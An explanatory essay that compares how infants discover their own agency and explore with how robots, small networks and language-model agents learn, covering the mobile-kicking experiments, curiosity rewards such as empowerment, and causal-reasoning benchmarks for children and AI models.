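Deployed AI models can improve with experience even when their weights don't change. A language model can follow a new notation after seeing a few examples in its input. A coding agent can write down why a test failed and avoid the same mistake a week later by rereading the note. Dupoux and colleagues' claim that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*" is therefore wrong if taken literally. However, the improvement disappears if the examples or the note are deleted.

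Some systems also change their weights. Titans, which Google researchers introduced around the start of 2025, has a memory module that updates itself as it processes input, and it changes more when the input is more surprising. Later that year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a language model to write study material from a passage and then fine-tune itself on that material. The model could then answer 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it was trained on more passages, it began to forget earlier ones.

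The code editor Cursor is a commercial example. In September 2025 the company behind it described how it retrained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions, and released new versions several times a day. The product was learning from use, even though each released version stayed fixed.

Dupoux and colleagues cite such methods, including work on language models, speech recognition and robots that adapt during use. They consider these "minor variations" on a rigid system, because a child learns a whole language and many new skills while already living in the world. A better version of their claim is that deployed systems seldom control their own learning. Cursor's engineers chose the reward and the retraining schedule, and the MIT team decided when to train the model and which texts to give it.

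Dupoux and colleagues also suggest counting how many attempts a system needs to master an unfamiliar video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language, and comparing that with how many people need. This may be a better test of learning than whether the weights change. An agent that relied entirely on written notes could still count as a good learner under it.

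## How infants discover that they can cause things

A baby that kicks to move a mobile must separate the effects of its own movements from everything else that happens. The baby starts with spontaneous, unplanned movements. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, date the first of these to about seven and a half weeks of gestation, and infants keep making them for months after birth.

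### Twitches and copies of motor commands

Networks in the brainstem produce most of a newborn's movements. In one-week-old rats, neurons in the red nucleus, a midbrain structure, become more active just before a forelimb moves, and stimulating them moves the limb. The primary motor cortex, which helps control movement in adults, can't do this yet. According to *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023), it starts out as a sensory area. Even in 20-day-old rats, neurons in its forelimb region fire only after the limb has moved.

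Much of the feedback infants respond to arrives during sleep. An eight-day-old rat twitches its limbs and whiskers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Even 200,000 a day is more than two a second, compared with about one retinal wave a minute. A twitch is brief and moves one part of the body while the rest is nearly still, so the brain receives a clear signal about that part. When a rat moves all four legs at once, its brain has a much harder time telling which command produced which sensation. Twitches therefore seem to help develop the body's sensory maps, much as retinal waves help develop vision.

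The brain also has to separate sensations it caused from those it didn't. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it can send a copy to other parts of the brain, called an efference copy or corollary discharge. These use the copy to predict the resulting sensation and subtract it:

unexplained sensation = sensation received − sensation predicted from the copy

If you press your own arm, your brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the feeling and cancel most of it. If someone else presses equally hard, your brain has no such copy and the feeling remains. This is probably why people find it so hard to tickle themselves.

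In 2016 Alexandre Tiriac and Mark Blumberg found that infant rats already suppress sensory feedback from their forelimb movements when awake, but not from the twitches they make during sleep. Feedback from twitches gets through as it would if something outside the rat had moved the limb. The suppression happened in a relay station in the brainstem, and when the researchers blocked inhibition there, feedback from waking movements reappeared.

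Copies of the twitch commands still seem to reach the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Since the cerebellum also receives the feedback, it could learn which sensation follows which command. James Dooley and colleagues reported in 2021 that it had done so in rats by day 20. At days 12 and 16, activity in one part of the thalamus lagged behind the twitch, but by day 20 the two coincided. The activity now came too early to be a response to feedback, and its timing depended on the cerebellum, so the brain was predicting the rat's movement. Stimulating the motor cortex doesn't produce even simple forelimb movements in rats until about day 25, so this prediction develops before the cortex can control the limb.

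### The dispute over the motor cortex

Blumberg and Adolph use this late development to question what psychologists infer from infants' behaviour. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulating the motor cortex produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested. The figure rose to the adult level of about 67% by days 81 to 90, several weeks after weaning. Researchers can't run this experiment on human babies, but strokes provide indirect evidence. A stroke in the motor cortex often paralyses an adult at once, while a similar stroke around birth usually causes no detectable disability for at least six months.

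In one experiment, newborns seemed to match numbers of objects to numbers of sounds. If the cortex can't yet direct the eyes, either lower parts of the brain did the matching or the looking doesn't reflect an understanding of number. Blumberg and Adolph argue that in either case, the experiment doesn't show that newborns have the same "core knowledge" as adults.

Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) reply in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* that adults also use regions below the cortex to process number and categories, so behaviour that those regions control could still reflect abstract thought. They also think the cortex may influence behaviour weakly from the start and more strongly over time, which would fit the same data.

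Aslin, Fox and colleagues, in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, object that most of the evidence comes from rodents and that none of it directly shows that the human cortex is disconnected from eye movements. They point out that young infants' looking often agrees with electrical activity in the cortex. Newborns prefer to look at faces, for example, and their cortex responds to face-like patterns. They also stress that the criticism applies only to babies under about four months, while most studies of infant thinking test older ones.

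In their answer, Blumberg and Adolph add that macaques gain cortical control at about the same stage of brain development as rats and cats. They also note that a correlation between brain activity and looking doesn't show that one causes the other. This second point is a good one, because lower brain regions could drive the looking and also send signals to the cortex. For example, a brain scan of a young rat would show its motor cortex active during movement, even though it was only receiving feedback.

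Blumberg and Adolph's dates for when the motor cortex begins to control movement are less secure for humans. They first proposed three to six months and later six months or more. Extrapolating literally from other species would put the onset at about 14 months, but the effects of early strokes often appear before then. They also describe magnetic stimulation inconsistently, writing in their first article that it moves newborns' limbs and in their reply that it produces only electrical activity in the muscles. They acknowledge that they found no cortical stimulation studies of eye movements in infants of any species.

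There is therefore good evidence of late control for the limbs, but only weak evidence for the eyes. Liu has the better argument about what infants understand, because we can't infer what a brain region can compute from the fact that it moves the eyes. But the dispute affects how to interpret the mobile experiment, because three-month-olds may learn to control their kicking before the motor cortex has much influence on their legs.

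### A ribbon between a foot and a mobile

Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee introduced the experiment in 1969 with 18 infants aged nine to 12 weeks. A baby lay under a mobile with wooden figures, and a silk cord tied its ankle to the bar that held the mobile. The harder the baby kicked, the more the figures moved and knocked together. *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016) reports that kicking rose from about ten kicks a minute to between 30 and 40 within five minutes. Infants kicked only about a third as much if the mobile they saw and heard moved independently of their kicks. In a later study, three-month-olds switched to favouring the other leg when that leg controlled the mobile.

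The traditional explanation is that the moving mobile is a reward, so babies repeat whatever came before it. *Meaning from movement and stillness* (Sloan, Jones and Kelso, 2023) tested this with 16 infants aged three to four months. Cameras recorded the positions of their feet and the mobile 100 times a second. In the first of four phases the mobile was still, and in the second an experimenter moved it. In the third, ribbons tied one foot to a sensor that made a motor turn the mobile. In the fourth, the ribbons were off and the mobile was still again.

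| Measurement | Experimenter moves the mobile | Foot moves the mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the tied foot and the mobile | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the free foot and the mobile | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Correlation between the two feet | 0.56 | 0.52 |

*On the emergence of agency* (Sloan and Kelso, 2022), the preprint of this study, swaps the last two figures in the right-hand column, but the main results match.

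When the mobile first moved by itself, the infants moved 34% less. This counts against the idea that a moving mobile simply excites babies or makes them kick. Movement was still low in the first minute after ribbons connected the infants to the mobile, at 6.4 metres a minute, then rose to 10.1 in each infant's most active minute. It stayed high, at 10.3, once the ribbons were disconnected, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to get the mobile moving again.

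The jump in correlation to 0.73 is weaker evidence of discovery than it looks. The foot controlled the motor, so the foot and the mobile would have moved together even if the baby had noticed nothing. Sloan and colleagues also calculated the correlations from the first minute of each phase, before the infants became more active. The rise in movement also looks smaller when compared with the first phase. The 34% drop implies that infants moved roughly nine metres a minute before the mobile moved at all, so even their most active minute was only about 10% above that.

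The pauses are more interesting. With the ribbons on, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then stopped for two or three. A baby that never stops can't tell whether the mobile would have moved anyway. One common measure of control makes this clear:

Δ*P* = *P*(mobile moves | baby kicks) − *P*(mobile moves | baby is still)

A baby's control over the mobile can be measured as the probability that the mobile moves when the baby moves, minus the probability that it moves when the baby is still. With the ribbons on, the difference is close to 1 − 0 = 1. If someone else moves the mobile half the time regardless of what the baby does, it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the baby never pauses, the second probability is unknown. Sloan and colleagues think that infants use the pauses to test their control, but infants also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile. The pauses may begin as a reaction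 to something new and provide useful evidence by accident.

Sloan and colleagues analysed one boy, infant 104, in detail. After about 95 seconds with the ribbons on, he suddenly began to move his foot nearly twice as fast, which they take to be the moment of discovery. Other infants sped up later or more gradually. But every uneven curve has a point where it rises fastest, so finding that point doesn't show that the infant discovered anything then. A larger study could test whether infants who speed up suddenly also react more strongly when the ribbon comes off.

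### The equations of Kelso and Fuchs

Kelso and Fuchs had already proposed that the baby and the mobile form a single system that can suddenly change its behaviour. Their model has three equations, in which a prime means a rate of change:

*x*″ + *x*′(*γ* + *αx*²) + *x*(*ω*₀² + *δx*²) = 0

*y*″ + *εy*′ + *Ω*₀²*y* = *cx*

*δ*′ = *ay*² − *κδ*

The first equation describes the position *x* of the baby's leg. With *γ* = −0.25 and *α* = 1, the term in the first brackets adds energy when the leg is near the middle of its swing and removes it further out, so the leg keeps kicking with roughly the same force. The second equation describes the position *y* of the mobile, which swings at its natural frequency, loses energy through damping *ε*, and receives a push *cx* from the leg. Without the ribbon, *c* is zero.

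The third equation describes how the mobile affects the baby. A larger swing raises *δ*, which makes the leg kick faster. When the mobile is still, *δ* fades at the rate *κ*. Kelso and Fuchs interpret *a* as the baby's attention. The simulated baby kicks 9.6 times a minute at *δ* = 0 and about 32 times a minute at *δ* = 4.9. Faster kicking brings the leg closer to the mobile's natural frequency, so the mobile swings further and *δ* rises again. This positive feedback levels off near that frequency.

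A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's stable behaviour when some quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes. In this model it can happen when the mobile has little damping. For *ε* = 0.75, the equations give roughly these kicking rates on either side of the thresholds:

| Change in attention | Kicks a minute before | Kicks a minute after |
|---|---|---|
| *a* rises past 0.163 | 22 | 34 |
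| *a* falls past 0.127 | 30 | 17 |

Between the thresholds, the baby can kick slowly or quickly at the same level of attention, depending on what it was doing before. If damping is above about 1.02, the jump disappears and kicking increases smoothly with attention. An experimenter could test this by changing the damping of a real mobile. Sloan's study didn't do this, and a motor turned its mobile, so the mobile had no natural swing for the kicks to match.

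The model explains the 1969 results well but fits Sloan's less well. In the third equation, it makes no difference who moves the mobile, so babies should kick faster when an experimenter moves it, but in Sloan's study they moved less. In the model, kicking also slows as soon as the ribbon comes off, averaging about a quarter below its peak over the next 96 seconds (the average length of Sloan's last phase), but the infants in the study didn't slow down.

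Sloan and colleagues looked for another sign of a phase transition. Systems usually become more variable and slower to recover from disturbances just before a transition. Infant 104 became less variable, while some other infants became more variable. Sloan and colleagues interpret this difference as several routes to agency, but the measurement can't test the theory if either pattern counts as support for it.

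### Whether kicking shows a sense of agency

In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built a simulated baby that had no representation of cause and effect. It still came to move the limb connected to the mobile more than the others. A rule such as "repeat the last movement if something interesting follows" could produce this pattern, because only one limb's movements are regularly followed by something interesting. The same criticism applies to Kelso and Fuchs, because nothing in their equations represents the baby's belief that it is moving the mobile. A sudden rise in kicking therefore doesn't show that a baby has formed that belief.

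*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the outcomes of its actions and comes to prefer the limb connected to the mobile. Simulated babies without such predictions can show the same preference, so the preference alone doesn't show whether a real baby is predicting outcomes. Kelso's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* similarly describes an infant who doubled her activity yet gave no sign of having discovered that she controlled the mobile.

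Zaadnoordijk's simulated baby did not kick even more after disconnection, so a further increase in kicking might be a better test. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* calls this an extinction burst, in which movement increases further and then decreases. Adults do something similar when they repeatedly press a lift button that has stopped working. Sloan's infants kept moving at their peak rate but did not clearly exceed it, so on average they did not pass this stricter test. They may have kept moving only because they were excited or frustrated.

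*From movement to action* combined the test with recordings of brain activity in infants of about three to four months. When their movements stopped producing sights and sounds, some infants' brains showed a response typical of a broken expectation. These infants also had a stronger burst of movement in the limb that had produced the sights and sounds. Because two quite different measurements agree, it is more likely that at least these infants expected their movements to have an effect. Other infants showed no such brain response, and the paper concluded that a sense of agency is only beginning to emerge at this age.

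Older infants provide clearer evidence. In *Infants in Control* (Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025), 45 infants aged six to ten months could uncover hidden pictures by moving their gaze across a screen, as if scratching a lottery ticket. The task tests control directly, using a movement that babies are good at. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reviews experiments in which infants of six to eight months anticipated a picture that their gaze would bring up. After learning that two actions had different effects, 12-month-olds could choose the right action for each effect, but seven-month-olds could not. A baby may therefore notice that it causes something months before it can choose between actions based on their results.

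### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers have long used random movement to teach robots about their bodies. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot without programming in how its parts were connected. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several possible models of itself. It then chose the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most. After 16 movements, it used its best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and developed a limp.

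In 2013, Hugo Gravato Marques and colleagues imitated twitches by activating one muscle at a time in a model leg and strengthening the connections between that muscle and the sensors that responded. The leg developed reflexes similar to those of animals without anyone specifying them. This supports the idea that isolated twitches make it easier to connect muscles to the right sensors, although it doesn't show that animals use the same learning rule.

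Other robots learn to cancel sensations they cause themselves. In 2018 Claus Lang, Guido Schillaci and Verena Hafner let a humanoid robot explore with its arm while a network learned to predict what its camera would see after each command. The prediction errors were larger when a person's arm was moving in view than when the robot saw only its own arm. The robot could also subtract its predicted arm from the image and keep track of an object hidden behind the arm. This is close to what an efference copy does, but the researchers chose in advance to give the network the commands.

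The approach now works on bodies that are difficult to model by hand. In 2025 Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues at MIT trained a vision system on a few hours of video of robots making random movements. For each visible point on the robot, it learned a table of numbers, *J*, that relates a small change in the motor commands to the movement of that point:

movement of the point ≈ *J* × change in commands

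If one motor moves a fingertip two millimetres per unit and another does not move it, the table records 2 and 0. The system could then control rigid and soft robots using a single camera. Random movement helped these robots learn what their motors do, but their designers had set them that task. No robot had to discover that some events depended on what it did and others did not.

### A small network that learns which changes it caused

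Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, tried to find out what a network needs for that discovery. A small recurrent network had to predict four fluctuating signals. It could also produce an action *a*, and this added 2*a* to the first signal. Ye proposes four conditions, to be met in order:

| Condition | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state that never resets | – | The state recovered 95% after a disturbance |
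| Actions that affect the input | 57% recovery of accuracy after disconnection | 75% |
| A running record of recent actions as an extra input | 12% of moments just after acting recognised | 57% |
| Learning to perceive before learning to choose actions | At best 61% of those moments recognised | 66% |

For the second condition, Ye compared a network whose actions depended on its own state with one that received random actions with similar statistics. In a further test, Ye trained both kinds of network to represent whether they were acting, and both reached more than 90% accuracy. Ye then removed that training signal. After 5,000 more steps, accuracy was 94.9% in the first network and 53.9% in the second (guessing gives about 50%). Ye concludes that a network keeps track of its own activity only if doing so helps it predict what happens next.

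The third condition is less of a discovery, because the extra input more or less indicates that the network has acted recently. The input is a running average that keeps 95% of its value at each step, so about 8% of an action's signal remains 50 steps after the action ends. Before Ye added this input, the network could account for its actions when making predictions but had no readable record of them once they stopped. The distinction is useful because a system can control something well without representing that it is in control.

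The support for the fourth condition is weak because 66% is only slightly better than 61% and most of Ye's results come from a single run. The network also produces random actions throughout the first phase of training, so it is more like a twitching rat than a baby that only watches. This makes the result compatible with the view of Zettersten and colleagues that infants' learning is active from the beginning.

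Ye also proposes a measure called agency gain. It compares two predictors that are identical except that only one receives the network's action:

agency gain = squared error without the action − squared error with it

Suppose the action is randomly +1 or −1, which changes the signal by +2 or −2. A predictor that isn't given the action does best by predicting no change, so its squared error is 4. A predictor that is given the action has almost no error, so agency gain is about 4. If the action is always +1, the first predictor learns to add 2, and agency gain falls to zero even though the network affects the world as much as before.

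Agency gain therefore measures how much knowing a varying action improves prediction, and it can be high in a system that has no control. In Ye's test, knowing the action removed 99% of the prediction error when actions were random and 81% after the network had learned to choose them. Ye's second test hides the action from the trained predictor and measures how much worse its predictions get. The result depends on the size of the actions, and the scores were highest for networks stuck on a constant action. A better measure would also test whether the system can bring about an effect that someone else specifies.

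Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, built on Ye's network and found that an agent can detect its own effects without changing its later behaviour. Two versions of an agent had almost the same agency gain, and both avoided a harmful action while they could use a memory of past events. When Han cleared that memory, the version that had also slowly changed its parameters always avoided the harm, and the other never did. The design partly guarantees this result, because the other version had nowhere else to store the lesson, but the experiment still distinguishes noticing that one caused something from being changed by it.

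### The same discovery in a language-model agent

A language model learns about causes in a different order from a baby. Its training text often describes people pressing switches and breaking windows, so it can describe cause and effect before it has ever acted. During pretraining, its predictions don't affect the text that comes next. When it later works as an agent, the surrounding program usually labels which text the model wrote and which came back from a tool. These labels serve part of the function of an efference copy, the brain's internal copy of a motor command, and the model doesn't have to discover them.

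A mobile experiment for such an agent would therefore need an effect that it couldn't have learned about from text. Researchers could give it several commands with meaningless names and a set of changing readings, and secretly let one command control one reading. In a control condition, the readings would replay a recording from another run, so they would change just as much but the agent couldn't influence them. Halfway through, the researchers would cut the connection without telling the agent.

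An agent that had discovered its influence should use the command that changes the reading more often, pause now and then to see whether the reading changes by itself, and try again when the connection fails. It should not do these things consistently in the control condition. Nobody should tell it to look for a connection, because a baby receives no such instruction. A capable agent might still pass by applying what it has read about controlled experiments. It would then have discovered that it can cause this particular effect, but not, as a baby does, that it can cause things at all.

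To test for that, researchers would have to study how the ability develops. They could adapt the test proposed for infant helplessness, with one copy of a model learning by acting and another learning from recordings of the same actions and results. If only the first became better at recognising its own effects in an unfamiliar environment, the improvement would have come from acting. They would also have to clear the agent's notes and transcript before the final test, as Han did, to find out whether there was a lasting change in the weights.

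In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested a related ability in language models. He inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he repeated the test after adding the pattern of activity for that word to the model's earlier processing, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. It seems to have compared the output with a trace of what it had been about to say, much as a brain compares a sensation with a copy of the motor command. Lindsey describes such abilities as unreliable, and the experiment tested whether the model recognized a word as its own, not whether it recognized its effects on its surroundings.

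## Curiosity and exploration

A baby who has discovered that kicking moves a mobile still has to decide what to look at and try next. Babies spend a lot of time on things that bring them neither food nor comfort. Psychologists attribute this to intrinsic motivation, a drive to act for information, novelty or control rather than for an external reward. Engineers have built several versions of this drive into artificial agents.

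### What holds an infant's attention

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed babies of seven and eight months a box that rose and fell, sometimes revealing a toy. Each toy appeared with its own fixed probability, anywhere from never to always. The display continued until the baby looked away for more than a second. The researchers then calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner that estimates probabilities from what it has seen so far:

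surprise = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the learner gave the event. Suppose the learner starts as if it had seen the toy present once and absent once. After ten appearances in a row, it gives another appearance a probability of 11/12, so that event carries 0.13 bits of surprise. Finding the box empty would carry 3.6 bits.

Babies were least likely to look away at events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a probability of 0.42. The effect was small. Babies were about 23% more likely to look away at an event two standard deviations from the average surprise. In a second experiment, toys popped out of three boxes. When the ideal learner predicted each event from the one before, babies were about four times as likely to look away at an event that far from the average. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes similar preferences for medium complexity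 in children and adults.

Babies also explore after a surprise. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events that seemed impossible. Babies who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen one apparently float tended to drop it. Kidd's finding that babies turn away from very surprising events may be different because a rare event in a random sequence gives a baby nothing to investigate, whereas a toy that seems to have passed through a wall does. Later work by Feigenson and Jasmin Perez supports this explanation, because babies lost their extra interest once they saw how the trick worked.

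Gal Raz and Rebecca Saxe argued in a 2020 review that infants' learning is active, motivated from within and dependent on the prefrontal cortex. Saxe's group has since recorded the gaze of 144 babies watching cartoon animals. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the babies looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, as a model of rational exploration predicted.

The evidence from the brain is less direct. In 2016 Denise Werchan and colleagues taught eight-month-olds that different speakers used different words for the same objects. When the speaker's rule changed, activity over part of the prefrontal cortex rose and the babies blinked more often. Blinking may reflect dopamine activity, but it is a rough measure. The experiment suggests that the prefrontal cortex takes part in learning by eight months, but it does not show that this region controls what a baby explores.

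### Three ways to reward curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward for an artificial agent is its own prediction error:

reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

An agent rewarded for prediction error stops earning reward from a light switch once it can predict the lamp. But if a pixel on a broken television turns black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is 0.5. That leaves a squared error of 0.25 every time, so the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn the way to its goal.

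According to BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning*, children don't get stuck like this because they prefer things that are hard to predict but still learnable. Kidd's results support only part of this. A fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise, close to the babies' preferred level, but nobody can learn to predict it. Babies might turn away from television static because it is too complex, rather than because they can tell it is unlearnable.

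A second kind of reward pays for learning progress, the drop in error over a recent window:

progress = average error in the earlier half − average error in the later half

The reward is the drop in the agent's error. For the broken television, the error stays at 0.25, so the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For a puzzle on which the error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3, and it returns to zero once the agent has mastered the puzzle. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put a robot dog on a baby's play mat and gave it this reward. The robot began by moving its body aimlessly and later concentrated on biting and hitting the toys that responded.

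The agent has to estimate its progress from noisy results. If it guesses coin tosses and compares its last ten guesses with the ten before, it will seem to have improved by at least 20 percentage points about a quarter of the time. With 100 guesses in each half, this happens only about 0.3% of the time, but the agent then reacts more slowly, so it may go on practising a skill it has already mastered. It may also give up on a valuable task that is very hard at first, before its error starts to fall.

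Empowerment rewards control. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its next state:

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of [*H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′|*A*)]

Here *s* is the current state, *p*(*a*) is how often the agent chooses each action, and *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the next state. *H*(*S*′|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. If a machine has four buttons that each lead to a different next state, and the agent presses each one a quarter of the time, the next state has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button the agent pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits.

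| Four-button machine | Uncertainty before knowing the action | Uncertainty after | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button has its own result | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two buttons share a result | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Every button gives one of four results at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| All four buttons are dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random machine scores zero, so an agent that seeks empowerment isn't drawn to random noise. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so unlike Ye's agency gain, it stays at 2 bits even if the agent presses the same button every time.

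However, the agent has to know what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment. If it assumes an untried button has a random result, it has no reason to press that button. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation, since ten presses of four buttons make about a million possible sequences. And empowerment ignores whether the results matter, so four shades of lamplight count as much as four different meals.

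### What children want from a machine

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested whether people look for control, variety or both. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of a star. The first always produced the same size, the second produced a size that depended on which slot the star went into, and the third produced sizes at random. Only the second offered both control and variety.

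The children understood the difference fairly well. When they had to make a star smaller than any they had seen, 46% chose the right slot on the right machine, compared with 81% of adults and the 33% expected from guessing. For making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults wanted to keep the machine with control and variety. For play, 59% of adults but only 31% of children chose it, and the children's choices were spread about evenly across the three machines.

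Yiu and colleagues conclude that people use gains in empowerment to guide their learning about causes. The machines people chose for work are weak evidence of a drive for control, because anyone who has to make a particular object needs a machine they can control. The choices for play are a better test of curiosity, and the children showed no preference for control when choosing a machine for play.

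An earlier experiment provides better evidence for the importance of action. Two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. They then pushed the car into the block themselves to turn on the light. When they had instead seen the car move by itself, they looked towards the light but didn't try to turn it on. They had learned that the two events went together, but acted on this only if they had seen a person cause the effect.

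In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 children, with an average age of nine, and 24 adults play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim. Players who got further had visited a wider variety of states and gained more empowerment. Information gain, measured by how new each combination of situation and action was, was not related to progress in the same way. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

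A good explorer may therefore need to look for novelty first and control later. But the correlation doesn't show what motivated the players, because someone who has made a pickaxe can reach more places and do more things, whatever their reason for making it.

### Childhood as a protected time for search

Gopnik's comparison of growing up to simulated annealing makes a claim about how children search. The method usually accepts a step that improves its current solution. It accepts one that makes the solution worse by *d* with probability

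exp(−*d*/*T*)

where *T* is a "temperature" that falls over time. For *d* = 2, it accepts 61% of such steps at *T* = 4 but only 2% at *T* = 0.5. The early willingness to get worse lets it escape from a mediocre solution. On Gopnik's account, children can afford to search this widely because adults feed and protect them, and adults then make use of what they learned.

The best-known evidence comes from the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. One blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires several together. Four-year-olds readily infer an AND rule when the evidence points to it, whereas adults tend to assume OR. In a related experiment (*Active inductive inference in children and adults*, 2023), 54 children aged about nine ran more elaborate tests than 50 adults and guessed substantially more complex rules. This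 fits the idea that children search more broadly, though a more complex guess isn't necessarily better.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik (2026), found that adults do much better when they run the tests themselves. The researchers divided 306 adults into three equal groups and gave each person a four-object version of the task. The table shows the results for the AND rule.

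| What the adults did | Chose the right rule | Identified the right objects |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw the results | 82% | 69% |
| Watched another person's tests | 69% | 45% |
| Chose tests but saw the results of another person's | 57% | 12% |

Guessing would get the rule right 50% of the time. Adults can therefore discover AND rules, and some of their earlier difficulty came from having to learn from evidence that someone else had chosen. They still found AND rules harder. Among those who ran their own tests, 34 of 51 got both the rule and the objects right for AND, compared with 48 of 51 for OR. The study included no children, so it doesn't show whether four-year-olds would still have an advantage.

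Other results count against the idea that children simply search more randomly. In 2019 Eric Schulz and colleagues had people look for rewards on a grid. Children aged seven to 11 chose uncertain squares more often than adults did, generalised less from one square to the next and earned less, but they weren't reliably more random. In the game Crafter, adults outscored children on every measure except breadth.

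The most defensible claim in Gopnik's account is that children are less committed than adults to familiar explanations. None of these experiments tests her evolutionary claim, that human childhood is long because exploring widely as a child helps people later in life. To test that, researchers would at least need to follow children into adulthood and see whether those who explored more widely became more capable.

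### Causal puzzles for children and AI

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with earlier results from four-year-olds and adults. When the evidence was ambiguous, most models leaned towards an OR rule, as adults do, even after hints that the machine followed an AND rule. The four-year-olds followed the hints. In a separate comparison, models tried fewer combinations of objects under an OR rule than under an AND rule, whereas the rule made little difference to how children explored.

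The researchers also gave the models a perfect set of test results, to separate exploring from reasoning. All of them did better on AND rules, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. That model sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent acting at random, so an agent can be good at interpreting evidence but bad at collecting it. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

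Samiei and colleagues gave six somewhat newer models the same task they had given adults. The table shows how often each model found both the objects and the rule.

| Solver | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
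| DeepSeek chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. It used an average of 10.4 tests on the AND puzzles it solved, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. With 32 possible answers, an ideal series of tests, each ruling out half of the remaining answers, would need about five. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still trail the "top" humans on AND rules, but they defined that group as people who got everything right.

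In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a harder puzzle. A hundred children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. An adult had told them that the keys matched the boxes by colour, but the number on a key had to match the number of shapes on the box. Although 66% of the children opened every box, only 15% then applied the true rule to new keys.

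The model that best fitted the children's behaviour generated new rules as it went along and allowed for a correct key sometimes failing. This explains why children often retried a key that had just failed. Qin and colleagues also had language models write candidate rules as short programs. GPT-5.2 could open all the boxes while tracking only one rule at a time, but its performance can't be compared directly with the children's because the models received written descriptions of the boxes and followed a different procedure.

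*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) measured how many attempts people and models needed to find each way of opening a lock. After their first success, people needed far fewer attempts, as did Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose average fell from 7.2 to 2.6. Gemini 3 Flash improved less, from 4.8 to 3.3, but it had less room to improve because it found its first solution faster.

The most recent models have made much larger gains. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. When it launched in March, people scored 100% and the best AI systems scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In a run with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions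 than the median person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not children, and the games have fixed rules and clear endings. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that current AI systems can't explore. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), Gopnik still maintains that children have abilities AI lacks, but efficient exploration of small, rule-bound worlds is no longer a good example of one.

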